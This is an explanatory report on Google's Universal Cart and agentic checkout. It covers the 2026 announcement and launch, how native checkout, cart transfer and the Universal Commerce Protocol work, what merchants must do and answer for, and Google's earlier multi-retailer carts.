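# Google's Universal Cart and agentic checkout

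## What Google announced in May 2026 and what has launched since

Universal Cart is Google's shopping cart for products from many retailers. Shoppers can save items, come back to them later, and pay either inside Google or on the retailers' sites. Google announced the cart on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference, and began offering it in the United States on 15 October 2026.

The cart is part of a wider effort called agentic commerce, in which AI agents carry out some or all of the steps of buying and selling for the shopper. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a person as well as answer questions. A chatbot that recommends a phone charger is giving advice, but it acts as an agent if it also finds a shop, puts the charger in a cart and pays for it. That last step is called "agentic checkout".

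### The announcement at I/O

Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) said that people would be able to add products to the cart while searching the web, chatting with Google's AI app Gemini, watching YouTube or reading Gmail. The cart would then track price drops and returning stock. Google also extended the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) to more countries and to hotel booking and food delivery. UCP is an open standard that agents use to find out what a shop supports, build a cart, check out and follow the order. Google also promised to bring the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for proving that a shopper authorised an agent's payment, to its own products, starting with Gemini Spark. According to heise online's *Google I/O 2026* (2026), Google meant this new personal agent to work on tasks by itself in the background.

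Vidhya Srinivasan, Google's vice president and general manager of ads and commerce, wrote the announcement and summarized it by saying, "We're building the foundation for agentic commerce" (Rogerson, *Google streamlines online shopping with Universal Cart*, 2026). On this account, the two protocols are that foundation, and the cart is the part shoppers see.

Google had already laid much of the groundwork, having published AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including PayPal and Mastercard, according to *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026). The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported three later steps. In November 2025, Google began to let people who were tracking an item's price have Google buy it once the price fell to a target, after an explicit confirmation. UCP followed on 11 January 2026, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as co-developers.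 On 5 May, two weeks before the conference, a Buy button that relied on UCP first appeared in ordinary Search results, on a listing for a Wayfair sofa. Google could therefore already take payment for a single item by the time of the conference. There it added a place to keep goods from several shops together and a commitment to bring AP2 to ordinary users.

The announcement raised questions about who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and whose interests a shopping agent serves when its maker also sells advertising to shops. Critics of UCP had already asked in January whether it would help shops set individual prices for each shopper. Retailers had to consider what they would lose if shoppers stopped visiting their sites, and whether companies other than Google could in practice compete under standards that anyone may use.

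### The parts behind the cart

Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and the app people use to talk to them. Google says these models do the cart's background work, so the cart should improve as they do. The app has more than a billion monthly users, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

The range of products the cart can hold depends on the Shopping Graph, Google's database of products for sale. Google says it contains more than 60 billion listings. A listing is one shop's offer of a product, so the same lipstick at ten shops can account for ten listings, and the number of different products must be much smaller. Because the cart displays prices and stock, keeping listings up to date matters as much as having many of them. PPC Land reported that in November 2025 the database had more than 50 billion listings and Google refreshed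 2 billion of them every hour, or about 4 per cent. The rest could be more than an hour old, which makes little difference for an item like a sofa but matters more for a discount that is about to end.

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computer programs send one another, such as how a program asks a shop whether an item is in stock and what form the answer takes. A protocol is open when its owner publishes the rules and lets any company build on them, as with the rules for email. The main reason to have one in shopping is to reduce the number of connections. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, pointed out that without a common standard every assistant needs its own connection to every shop. Ten assistants and a thousand shops would need 10,000 connections, whereas with a shared protocol each of the 1,010 parties does the work once. Openness applies only to the rules and does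 not oblige Google to show any particular shop in its cart.

The remaining part is much older than AI. When someone pays by card online, five parties are normally involved:

| Party | Role in a card payment |
|---|---|
| Shopper | Holds the card and agrees to the purchase |
| Merchant | Sells the goods and asks for the money |
| Payment processor | Handles card payments on the merchant's behalf |
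| Card network | Carries messages between the merchant's side and the issuer, and sets the rules (Visa and Mastercard are networks) |
| Card issuer | The bank or company that gave the shopper the card, and that approves or declines each charge |

When a shopper buys a $60 phone case by card, the merchant sends the card details and the amount to its processor. The processor sends a request over the card network to the issuer, which checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and answers within seconds. The issuer later sends the money, minus fees, to the merchant's side. If the shopper disputes the charge, the issuer can use the same network to reclaim the money from the merchant's side, which is called a chargeback.

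Google is not one of these five parties when a shopper uses Google Pay to buy from a retailer. Google Pay supplies the details of a card stored in Google Wallet, Google's app for cards, tickets and receipts, and the retailer remains the seller. Adding an agent is more awkward because merchants and issuers usually take a completed online checkout as a sign that the cardholder agreed to the purchase. That sign is less reliable once software can complete the checkout, and AP2 is Google's attempt to provide better evidence.

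### Promise and delivery

The table compares the May timetable for the cart and for AP2 with the position in early December 2026.

| Promise of 19 May 2026 | Timing given in May | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Cart in Google Search, US | Summer 2026 | Launched 15 October |
| Universal Cart in the Gemini app, US | Summer 2026 | Launched 15 October |
| Universal Cart in YouTube | After Search and Gemini, no date | No launch reported |
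| Universal Cart in Gmail | After Search and Gemini, no date | No launch reported |
| AP2 in Google's products, starting with Gemini Spark | "In the coming months" | Launched 17 November in Tasks, the renamed Spark, apparently in the US only |

The cart missed its planned summer launch by about three weeks. *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026) announced its arrival in time for the holiday season, but it did not reach everyone on the first day. Barry Schwartz, who edits a search engine news site, thought most people began to see it between Friday 16 October and the end of that weekend (*Google Universal Cart In Search Is Live*, 2026). *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons* (Rijo, 2026) cites both this estimate and another trade report, which put wide availability at 23 October. Google has not said when the rollout will be complete or what share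 of US users can see the cart, so these outside observations are the best evidence available.

By the start of November, many Americans were seeing the cart in ordinary searches. Rijo described a cart icon at the top right of the results page, and "Add to cart" and "Buy now" buttons beneath the link to the retailer's own site. At launch, Google named Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart and Wayfair as participants, along with "many Shopify merchants", meaning shops that run on Shopify's e-commerce software. Rijo's example was an offer from Casely, a phone case seller that Google had not named but that may be one of the Shopify merchants. The six named retailers give a poor idea of how many shops take part, and Google has published no count.

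No launch of the cart on YouTube or Gmail had been reported by early December, but the latest detailed account dates from 1 November, so a later release is possible. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*, compared Google's October post with the one from May and found no mention in the October post of either service or of whether Google still planned to add them. The October post also left out a feature Google had shown in May, which checks whether the parts for a home-built computer fit together. These omissions are weak evidence that Google has dropped any of these plans, and it has not missed a deadline for YouTube or Gmail because it never set one.

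AP2 arrived in a product with a new name. Li (2026) reports in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that Google merged Spark into the main Gemini app on 12 October as a mode called "Task". Steele (2026) confirmed in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that Tasks is the former Spark. Google at first offered Tasks only to paying subscribers. On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that it was now free in six countries and that further features would start in the United States.

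The new features included purchases. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reported that payments go through AP2 and that Google works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa so that the agent pays with a digital token in place of the real card number. In one of Woodward's examples, Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked about wattage and colour, found a code for $10 off and checked out through Google Pay. The features came two days short of six months after the conference, which fits the stated timeframe of "the coming months".

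It is unclear where people can use these payments. Rijo listed them among the features that start in the United States, but also noted that Google's post did not specify where payments would be available. In the same week, Google Wallet added an "Agents" page where users can track what Gemini has bought for them. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, found a Google support page that limits this feature to the United States and requires a US payment profile. It would be odd for Google to offer payments in countries where buyers could not see their purchases, so payments are probably limited to the US too, and free access to Tasks in Japan or India probably does not include them.

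The November release was also more cautious than Google's May announcement. At the conference, Google described a shopper who names the brands, the products and a spending limit, and an agent that buys when those conditions are met. Tasks has the spending limit, but Steele reported that Gemini asks for the user's approval before it hands over payment details. It is designed to pause before it clicks "Buy", so for now the shopper still has to approve the purchase when it happens.

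Google said in November that it would next integrate UCP into Gemini, according to Newsroom America. The cart in the Gemini app already uses UCP for checkout, so the remark presumably concerns the agent in Tasks. If so, what Google had presented in May as one package existed in November as two separate parts: a cart that people fill and pay from themselves, using UCP, and an agent that shops on request and pays through AP2.

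## What Universal Cart does and how it differs from other carts

Universal Cart saves product offers, keeps checking them, and lets the shopper pay for some of them. The shopper fills the cart and decides when to buy. In May, Tom's Guide's *Google’s new 'Universal Cart' can monitor prices, suggest products* (2026) said in its headline that the cart could "even buy items for you", but Google said that an agent paying through AP2 makes such purchases.

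### What the cart stores and checks

Any item from a Google product listing can go into the cart, according to Android Authority's *Google is transforming your online shopping cart into something much smarter* (2026). People can save far more items than they can buy through Google, because checkout works only with participating shops. Items saved in Search also appear in the Gemini app, and vice versa, according to EconoTimes' *Google Brings Universal Cart to Search and Gemini in U.S. Rollout* (2026). Android Central's *Forget CamelCamelCamel* includes Amazon among the shops whose goods can appear in the cart, but Google's announcement does not mention Amazon, so that claim is unconfirmed.

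Universal Cart alerts shoppers when a saved item drops in price or returns to stock, but Google does not specify in its announcement whether the cart also checks other stores for that item. If a shopper saves headphones from Target at $90 and Walmart then cuts the same model to $75, an alert that covers only Target's price would miss the better offer. Google's promise that the cart will find "deals" may include such cases.

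Price history shows what an item cost earlier, which helps a shopper judge a sale. A "40% off" label on a $60 blender means little if the blender cost $62 for most of the past three months. Google announced price history in May, but neither EconoTimes nor Ubergizmo's *Google Universal Cart Launches For Easier Online Shopping* (2026) mentioned it in October, so it may not have been part of the launch.

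EconoTimes wrote that the cart can show promo codes, while Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* that it adds them automatically. If the cart only shows a code, a shopper in a hurry could overlook it and lose the discount.

The cart also suggests which of the cards saved in Google Wallet to use, based on their rewards. On a $200 pair of boots, for example, a card that pays back 2 per cent on everything would earn $4. A card that pays back 5 per cent at clothing shops would earn $10, but only $2 if the holder has reached a quarterly spending cap that lowers the rate to 1 per cent. To choose correctly between them, the software needs the reward rates, the category the card issuer gives the shop, and the amount the holder has already spent towards the cap. Google says the cart takes account of card perks, loyalty schemes and shops' offers, but has not explained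 whether it tracks such caps.

### Other kinds of cart

Most of these functions exist elsewhere. What is unusual is to have them in one place for goods from many shops.

| Tool | Goods from several shops | Price alerts | Payment | Delivery and returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish list | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No order to deliver |
| Price tracker, such as CamelCamelCamel | CamelCamelCamel covers Amazon only | Yes | No, it links to the shop | No order to deliver |
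| One retailer's basket | No | Rarely | One checkout | That retailer |
| Amazon's basket | Yes, from sellers on Amazon | Through other Amazon tools | One checkout, run by Amazon | Amazon or the seller, under Amazon's rules |
| Universal Cart | Yes | Yes | Google Pay or the shop's own site, at shops that take part | Each shop, under its own rules |

Amazon's basket looks the most similar, since it can also hold goods from many sellers. But Amazon runs the marketplace, so it collects the money, sets minimum terms for returns and often ships the goods from its own warehouses, even when another business is the seller. Google does none of this for Universal Cart. However the shopper pays, the retailer remains the merchant of record, which means it is legally the seller and is responsible for the charge, tax, delivery and returns.

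If a shopper's cart holds, say, running shoes from Nike, a face cream from Sephora and a lamp from Target, checkout produces three separate orders. The shopper gets three order confirmations and usually three parcels on different days. If the lamp arrives broken, Target has to deal with it, and the other two orders are unaffected. If the shopper wants to return everything, they have to read three sets of return rules and wait for three refunds.

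Universal Cart looks like one cart on the screen, but it is probably a set of smaller carts, one for each shop. ChatAI's *Google’s Universal Cart Uses AI to Find Deals Across the Web* (2026) reported in May that shoppers would complete purchases separately for each retailer. ChatAI is a minor site, but the design of UCP supports its account. Google's *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* describes an option for agents to put several items in a cart at once "from a single store". Schwartz, however, wrote that shoppers can put products from several merchants in one cart and "check out in a single" cart, which could suggest one payment for everything.

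Separate orders can also cost more. Suppose each of the three items costs $30, and each shop charges $6 for delivery on orders under $35. The shopper pays $90 for the goods and $18 for delivery. A marketplace that applied the same $35 threshold to the whole basket would deliver them free. A cart that finds the cheapest offer for every item could increase delivery charges by spreading a purchase over more shops.

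### The custom PC

In Google's main example of the cart's reasoning, a person is building their first computer from parts sold by several retailers. The cart is meant to warn them if two parts are incompatible and suggest alternatives. This is a good test case because a beginner can easily make an expensive mistake. The task is also feasible, since specialist websites such as PCPartPicker have long checked compatibility using databases of technical specifications.

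The check needs different data for different parts:

| Parts | Data needed | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and motherboard | The socket on each | A processor for AMD's AM5 socket and a board with the older AM4 socket |
| Memory and motherboard | The memory generation of each | DDR5 memory and a board for DDR4 |
| Graphics card and case | The card's length and the free space in the case | A 336 mm card and 320 mm of space |
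| Power supply and everything else | The supply's output and the power each part draws | Parts that draw 525 watts and a 500-watt supply |
| Processor and the motherboard's firmware | The firmware version on the board in the box | A new processor and a board that left the factory before it came out |

The socket and memory checks are the easiest, because each compares one fact about each of two parts. The software still has to identify the exact product, though. Some motherboards come in DDR4 and DDR5 versions whose names differ by only a few characters, and if a shop mixed them up in its listing, the check would give the wrong answer.

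Other checks involve more than two parts. A case with 360 mm of free space can take a 336 mm graphics card. If the builder also installs a radiator and fans with a combined thickness of 52 mm at the front, only 308 mm remains and the card no longer fits, although each part fits the case by itself. Similarly, parts can together overload a power supply that could handle any one of them.

The cart may be unable to check firmware compatibility from listings alone. Firmware is the built-in software that starts the computer, and a motherboard may need a newer version to recognise a newer processor. Motherboards with the same product number can have different versions, depending on when they were made. At best, the cart could warn the buyer to ask the shop. It also couldn't account for parts the buyer already has at home unless the buyer mentioned them.

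Google has not explained where the technical data would come from. According to its post on the UCP updates, agents can get details "like variants, inventory and pricing" from a shop's catalogue. These details can show that a graphics card is in stock at $549, but not that it is 336 mm long. Google could take the missing facts from listings, manufacturers' pages or what its Gemini models learned in training. Each of these can be incomplete or out of date, and a language model may fill gaps with plausible guesses.

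A missed conflict is worse than a false warning, which may lead the builder to replace a part that would have worked. Separate orders make a missed conflict harder to fix. If the processor came from one shop and the motherboard from another, both shops delivered what the customer ordered and neither part is faulty, so the builder depends on each shop's policy for opened boxes.

None of this has had a public trial. Google did not mention the compatibility check in its October launch post, so the check may not yet be part of the product.

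### The lack of independent tests

No reviewer appears to have published a hands-on test of the cart between its launch and early December 2026. Ubergizmo reported that a limited number of users had access before 15 October, but there are no detailed accounts from them either. Rijo's report on the new buttons in Search confirms that the cart exists and where it appears, but not whether its advice is good. The images of phone screens in Constantin's launch story came from Google, with a note that they are simulated.

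The claims about compatibility and savings therefore rest on Google's own descriptions and demonstrations. A reviewer could easily run a basic test, such as adding an AM5 processor and an AM4 motherboard to see whether a warning appears, or following 50 saved items for a month and counting how many price cuts led to an alert while the lower price was still available. To test savings, the reviewer would also have to include delivery charges and compare the total with the cheapest basket a careful shopper could find by hand.

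### Google's earlier carts

Google has offered a cart for several retailers before, under the same name. That cart grew out of Google Express, a same-day delivery service that started in San Francisco. *Retailers pass on Google Express* (Gupta, 2014) covered the service while Google was extending it to other cities.

In March 2018, Google (2018) introduced Shopping Actions, a programme that let retailers sell through Search and the voice-controlled Google Assistant "with a universal cart". In Google's example, a shopper finds Target hand soap in Search and adds it to the cart, later adds foil by speaking to a Google Home speaker, and pays for both together in a checkout run by Google. Retailers paid Google only when they made a sale. Google reported from internal data that baskets at participating merchants grew by about 30 per cent on average. This figure measures how much customers bought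 at a time, so it gives little indication of how many people used the cart.

The following year Google dropped the Express brand. Chatterjee (2019), in *Making it easier to shop across Google*, announced that Express would merge into a redesigned Google Shopping, with a "Google guarantee" for buyers whose orders came late or who had trouble getting a refund. When the new version arrived that September, Android Police's *Google Express is now Google Shopping feed and YouTube integration coming soon* (2019) noted that Google would handle returns for purchases made directly through the service. PYMNTS attributed the end of Express to Google being neither a retailer nor a logistics company. Google had tried to compete with Amazon, but in PYMNTS's view it only organised information from other companies' shops.

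Direct purchases continued under the name Buy on Google. Marketplace Pulse's *Google Kills Its Shopping Marketplace* reported that Google cut its commission to zero in July 2020 and had attracted nearly 8,000 sellers by the end of that year, most of whom already sold on Amazon or eBay. By May 2021, Google's head of commerce, Bill Ready, was saying, "We’re not a retailer; we’re not a marketplace." Buy on Google ended in the United States on 26 September 2023 in Search and Shopping, and on 26 October on YouTube (Google, 2023).

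A Google spokesperson called Buy on Google a small feature that "a very limited number of merchants used", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Shutter Buy On Google Program In US* (2023). Marketplace Pulse argued that sales were probably low because shoppers had no clear reason to use the feature, that sellers may have preferred to have customers on their own sites, and that the marketplace competed with Google's shopping ads for revenue. These explanations are compatible, but Google confirmed only the small number of merchants and published no sales figures.

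Universal Cart avoids some of these problems. Shoppers can save goods from shops that have not joined, so the cart is of some use even if few merchants take part. It can also send the chosen items to a retailer's own site for payment, which suits retailers that want customers there. Google was testing a version of this in 2023, when it replaced Buy on Google with links to a retailer's checkout with the product already in the basket. Universal Cart also adds the background checks, which give people a reason to save an item before they are ready to buy it.

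With the new cart, Google also no longer promises to step in when an order goes wrong, as it did in 2019, and shoppers lose the single combined checkout. In *Goodbye Buy on Google search shopping*, Chrome Unboxed regretted the old cart's closure in 2023 because the cart let people bundle purchases and avoid separate fees from different stores.

Whether shoppers will form the habit is as uncertain as it was for earlier carts. Matt Maher, head of the retail technology firm M7 Innovations, doubted it in Modern Retail's *Google’s Universal Cart will soon be available to Walmart, Target shoppers* (2026). He did not expect people to check Google's cart regularly for deals or return after a long time to finish a purchase, and thought shoppers did this only at Amazon, and perhaps Walmart and Target. He said this in June, before anyone could use the cart. Price alerts might weaken his objection, since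 they can bring back shoppers who have forgotten about the cart, but Google has released no figures on how many people return to buy.

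## Checkout on Google and who the seller is

Shoppers can buy the items in Universal Cart by paying inside Google with Google Pay (native checkout) or by sending the items to the retailer's site and paying there (cart transfer). An AI agent can also place an order by using a shop's ordinary web pages as a person would. This is called a store-page agent, and Google has offered a restricted version since November 2025 under the name "agentic checkout". In each case the shop charges the card and is the seller, but what it learns about the customer varies considerably.

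### Four ways to complete a purchase

| Way to buy | Who places the order | Who charges the card | What the shop sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native checkout | The shopper, by tapping "Pay with GPay" on Google's screen | The shop, through its payment processor | The order and the buyer's details, but no visit to its site |
| Cart transfer | The shopper, on the shop's site | The shop, as for any web order | Nothing until the transfer, then an ordinary visit |
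| Google's agentic checkout, as launched in 2025 | Google's software, after the shopper taps "Buy for me with GPay" | The shop, using card details from Google Pay | An order on its site, but no visit from the shopper at checkout |
| Other store-page agents | The agent or the shopper, depending on the product | The shop, using whichever card the agent or shopper enters | A visit that may look like a person's |

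In native checkout, the shop learns about the buyer in stages. According to Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, a guide for developers, Google first sends the shop the chosen items and the shopper's city, state and ZIP code. The shop sets the prices, delivery options, fees and estimated tax and sends them back for Google to display. In Google's example, $100 running shoes and a $25 T-shirt come to $145.99 for a buyer in Sunnyvale, California. When the buyer switches to an address in Mountain View, the shop raises the delivery charge from $5 to $6 and the tax from $10.50 to $11.20.

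Google sends the shop the buyer's name, email, phone number and full address only after the buyer taps "Pay with GPay". A shopper who sees the total and leaves without tapping stays anonymous, and the shop knows only their ZIP code and which shoes they considered. If the shopper does tap, the shop updates the total one last time after receiving the buyer's details. Google then sends a payment token in place of the card details, along with information that helps the shop spot fraud, such as the buyer's IP address. The shop's payment processor uses the token to charge the card.

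Under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*, an AI agent can help with steps before payment, such as adding items or choosing an address, but the shopper must review and place the order on a fixed screen that the agent doesn't control. The exception is a checkout that supports AP2's mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a shopper allowed an agent to do.

Google's agentic checkout, by contrast, offers to buy a tracked item once the price falls to the shopper's target. Srinivasan's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (2025) named Wayfair, Chewy and Quince among the first participating shops. According to an earlier version of Google's help page, once the shopper confirmed, the agent visited the merchant's website, checked that the price matched the authorised amount, and bought the item with Google Pay.

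Google tells merchants that UCP lets an agent exchange information directly with the shop's computer systems. An agent that buys through such an interface is a protocol agent. It receives the price and stock as data, whereas a store-page agent has to read them off the page, find the right size in a menu and type an address into a form. A page redesign can therefore confuse a store-page agent but not a protocol agent. However, a protocol agent can buy only from shops that have built the interface, while a store-page agent can attempt a purchase on any site that does not block it.

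By this definition, Google's agentic checkout began as a store-page agent, though it worked only at eligible shops and at a price the shopper had confirmed. Google later removed the visit to the merchant's website from its help page, perhaps because it had moved the feature to UCP, or perhaps just to shorten the page. Gemini's Tasks mode also appears to work on shops' pages, since it pauses before it clicks "Buy" and Google described the UCP integration as a later step.

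### A transfer in one direction

Universal Cart keeps saved items on Google's side. Google's *购物车 API 实现*, the Chinese version of its technical guide to cart transfer, explains that Google sends the shop the whole list in a single request when the shopper taps the transfer button, rather than contacting it each time someone adds a product. The shop responds with a link to a cart on its own site that already contains the goods. Saving an item therefore doesn't reserve the stock or the price.

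Google's *Cart API* guide describes the transfer as "one-way". Suppose a shopper sends a $40 kettle and a $25 toaster to a shop's site, removes the toaster there, buys the kettle and later returns to Google's cart. Both items are probably still in it, because the transfer doesn't require the shop to report what happened next. The shopper could then buy the kettle again by mistake. If they transfer the items again, the result depends on whether the shop replaces its old cart or adds the items to it.

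Shops can narrow this gap. Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* describes testing tools that include optional functions for retrieving and updating a cart after the transfer. Google could in principle use these functions to find out that the toaster had gone. But a shop can support cart transfer without them, so shoppers cannot count on the two carts matching.

### What the merchant of record answers for

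The retailer stays the merchant of record, or legal seller, in both native checkout and cart transfer. It therefore handles the order, but many things that affect a sale happen before the order is placed.

| Matter | Who is responsible | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Merchant | Its payment processor charges the card |
| Tax | Merchant | It calculates the tax for the buyer's address |
| Delivery | Merchant | It sets the options and ships the goods |
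| Returns and refunds | Merchant | Its return policy applies, and Google refers to it on the checkout screen |
| Customer service | Merchant | Google's order confirmation links to the merchant's contact details |
| Ranking of products | Google | It decides which offers appear and in what order |
| Browsing on Google | Google | The merchant does not see which rival products the shopper compared |
| Abandoned cart on Google | Google | The merchant sees nothing of it before a transfer or checkout |

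Google Pay does not change the merchant's duties. According to Google's *Pay on an app or website*, the transaction is between the merchant and the card issuer, and Google cannot start a refund or handle a dispute. A shopper whose parcel never arrives has to contact the merchant and, if that fails, ask the issuer for a chargeback.

Google also promises that merchants of record keep "full control" over their customer relationships and data. This is roughly true of the order but too broad for what happens before it. If someone compares five phone cases on Google, saves one for two weeks and then deletes it, the shop that sells the case never learns of their interest. On its own site, the shop could have recorded the visit and perhaps sent a reminder. Google gives participating shops an analytics page with figures on their UCP checkouts, but Rijo noted in November that retailers could not see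 saved carts.

The status also doesn't make clear who should correct the mistake when an agent orders the wrong item. In its earlier help page on agentic checkout, Google told shoppers to contact Google. In the later version, it sends them to the merchant, even though the merchant may have shipped exactly what Google's software ordered. Legal responsibility for the mistake is a separate question.

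### What a shop must do to take part

Shops manage their participation in Merchant Center, the Google service where they submit product data for ads and listings. Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* requires shops to have an account in good standing, with products approved for free listings. For native checkout, they must also state their return policy, including the cost and time limit for returns, and supply a web address, email address or phone number for customer service.

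Shops can then choose how to sell each product. Google offers native checkout only for products whose "checkout_eligibility" attribute the shop has set to true. Once a shop supports cart transfer, Google includes every eligible product unless the shop sets "cart_eligibility" to false. A furniture shop could therefore sell cushions on Google and still bring sofa buyers to its own site, where it can explain the choice of fabrics.

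Many products do not qualify for native checkout. Google excludes subscriptions, engraved goods, used and refurbished items, final-sale goods, pre-orders, alcohol and anything that needs freight delivery. It also excludes gift orders that hide the price from the recipient, a drawback for a cart that arrived in time for the holidays. Shoppers can still send an order to someone else. In Google's example for developers, John pays for shoes that go to Alice.

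To offer checkout on Google, a merchant completes the technical work, fills in an interest form and waits for Google to select it, according to Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center*. A merchant that builds its own connection therefore pays for the work before it knows whether Google will accept it. Merchants that use an outside e-commerce platform have to ask the platform about its plans. In October, *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the tools were still reaching US merchants gradually.

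*Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site* (Southern, 2026) reported on 16 September that Google was adding cart transfer and checkout testing to these tools. Merchants can now simulate a transfer or a purchase in a test environment before they go live. A shop that wants only cart transfer has a shorter checklist, without the product warnings and customer service details. For native checkout, a shop must build functions that start, update and complete a purchase. It must also send order updates to Google and accept an addendum to the programme's terms. Google's support team then reviews the integration.

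A shop can leave by removing the UCP add-on from its account, but Google warns that the shop can then no longer show or sell products in agentic shopping.

### When the price, stock or order changes

A price can change while an item sits in the cart. Suppose a shopper saves a $60 lamp and the shop then raises the price to $66. In native checkout, the shop supplies the current price when checkout begins, so the shopper should see $66 before paying, even if Google's listing is out of date. Google tells merchants that a price should not rise at checkout, though it may fall if a promotion applies. This guidance means shops should keep their listings accurate, but it does not entitle the shopper to the old price.

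The total may change after the shopper taps "Pay with GPay", because the shop gets the full street address only then and may have to recalculate tax and delivery. In a ZIP code that spans two tax districts, for instance, the tax could go up slightly. Google's developer guide does not say whether the shopper has to approve the new total.

Agentic checkout has a stricter rule and is designed to buy only if the final price is no higher than the total the shopper confirmed, so a rise from $80 to $81 should stop the purchase. The same help page elsewhere mentions only prices that change "significantly", so it is unclear whether a rise of a few cents would stop it. The target price covers only the item, so a shopper who sets a target of $80 could pay $93 with tax and delivery, although Google shows an estimate of the full cost before asking for confirmation.

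If an item sells out, the shop can report this when native checkout begins. If nothing in the order is available, no checkout opens, and the shop can offer a link to its site. If only one of several items is unavailable, the UCP standard treats the problem as one Google can fix, for example by letting the shopper remove that item and buy the rest. In agentic checkout, the purchase fails if the item has sold out, and Google notifies the shopper. A shop could still sell its last lamp in a physical store moments after an online order for it goes through. As merchant of record, the shop would then have to find another lamp or refund the online shopper.

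Member discounts are a bigger problem for native checkout. Suppose a shop charges $120 for a pair of shoes but $102 to members who sign in. UCP's identity linking feature is meant to carry such benefits over by connecting a shopper's store account to Google. Search Engine Journal explained that without it, a Nike member who buys through an AI agent loses member prices and free shipping. The standard already includes identity linking, but Google still lists it as "coming soon" in Merchant Center. With cart transfer, the shopper can sign in on the shop's site and pay $102.

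A shopper who sees a member price on Google may not end up paying that price. Under UCP, a shop may apply a discount provisionally when Google reports that the shopper qualifies, but it must verify the claim before completing the sale. If the proof fails, the shopper must supply valid proof or continue without the discount. Agentic checkout does not support loyalty rewards or promo codes. A code open to everyone is easier to handle in ordinary listings. In Rijo's phone case example, one took $10.50 off a $70 price inside Google's own panel.

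Google lets shops set different return rules for different products, so three items from the same shop can fall under more than one return policy. If three $40 shirts qualified for free delivery on orders over $100, whether the shopper loses the free delivery by returning one depends on the shop's terms. Google does not calculate or issue the refund. The money goes back to the original payment method, and Google warns that it can take two to four weeks to appear on a statement. The refund does not appear in the Google Pay or Google Wallet history, so the shopper has to check with the bank.

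### Why shops join or hold back

Google makes the fullest case for joining, and it has an interest in persuading shops. It tells them they can "connect with high-intent shoppers", meaning people close to buying. It also promises larger orders through Universal Cart and fewer abandoned purchases. The claim about abandonment is plausible, because someone on a phone who finds a $25 shirt at an unfamiliar shop may give up when asked to create an account and type in a card number. Google Pay already has the card and address. In its help pages, however, Google writes only that native checkout "may help" to reduce abandonment, and it gives no figures there.

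The main reason for a retailer to hold back is that it loses the shopper's visit to its own site, which Rijo describes as "where they usually learn about a shopper". Native checkout also gives up a benefit that Google's guide to cart transfer lists for merchants, "upselling and cross-selling on your website", which means persuading customers to choose a more expensive model or add a related product. If a shop's average order is $70 on its own site, including $10 of extras noticed on the way to checkout, and $60 on Google, it needs about 17 per cent more orders on Google to take in the same revenue.

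Universal Cart also affects the retailer's direct relationship with the customer. A shop can follow up a basket abandoned on its own site with a reminder or an advert, and MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) pointed out that Universal Cart changes where the data for such adverts sits. TechWyse, a marketing agency, warned in *Google's Universal Cart Moves Shopping Closer to AI-Controlled Checkout* that shoppers may compare products, decide when to buy and weigh up discounts inside Google before they reach the retailer, which then has little chance to influence the choice. The same is true of cart transfer, though the retailer at least gets a visit at the end.

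How many visits shops lose will depend partly on which button is most prominent. In the Search results Rijo described, it was the link to the shop's own site, filled in blue across the full width of the panel. But in Google's mock-up of the cart, which is labeled a preview, "Buy now" comes first and the button for checking out on the retailer's site is underneath. If the finished cart looks the same, many customers of shops that offer both options may choose "Buy now" and never reach the shop's site.

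## The Universal Commerce Protocol: how an agent and a shop complete a sale

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) removes the need to build a separate connection between every agent and every shop. Handa and Gupta (2026), two Google engineering managers, call this problem the "N x N integration bottleneck" in *Under the Hood*. In PPC Land's example, 50 agents and 50 shops would need 2,500 connections. With UCP, each shop publishes one profile and each agent needs one program that can read such profiles, so the same group would need about 100 profiles and programs in total.

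This count leaves out the work each shop still has to do to connect its own stock, tax and delivery systems to UCP.

### What the shop and the agent publish

A shop puts its profile at a fixed place on its website, under the path /.well-known/ucp. The profile is a short file for software to read. Under the current UCP specification, dated 25 August 2026, it can contain these parts:

| Part of the profile | What it covers | Example |
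|---|---|---|
| Service | A line of business, and where agents should send requests | Shopping |
| Capability | A function the shop supports | Checkout, cart, order updates |
| Extension | An optional addition to a capability | Discounts, which extend checkout and cart |
| Payment handler | A way to take payment, with the settings it needs | Google Pay, Shop Pay |
| Public keys | Data for checking that a message came from the shop | A key that verifies the signature on an order update |

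When a shopper asks an agent to buy a lamp, the agent can download the lamp shop's profile, see that the shop supports checkout, and send a request to the address listed in the profile. Every request includes a link to the agent's own profile, which lists the capabilities and payment handlers the agent supports. The shop downloads the agent's profile unless it already has a recent copy.

An agent and a shop can therefore deal with each other without registering first. The specification calls this "permissionless onboarding", but shops can still turn agents away. It advises shops to confirm each agent's identity and keep a list of approved agents.

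### The namespace check

Any company can add functions to UCP without applying to a central registry. Each function's name begins with its creator's web domain written backwards, which is meant to stop one company from defining functions in another's name. The official checkout function is called dev.ucp.shopping.checkout because the project owns the domain ucp.dev. A payment company that owned example.com could publish a function for instalment plans as com.example.payments.installments.

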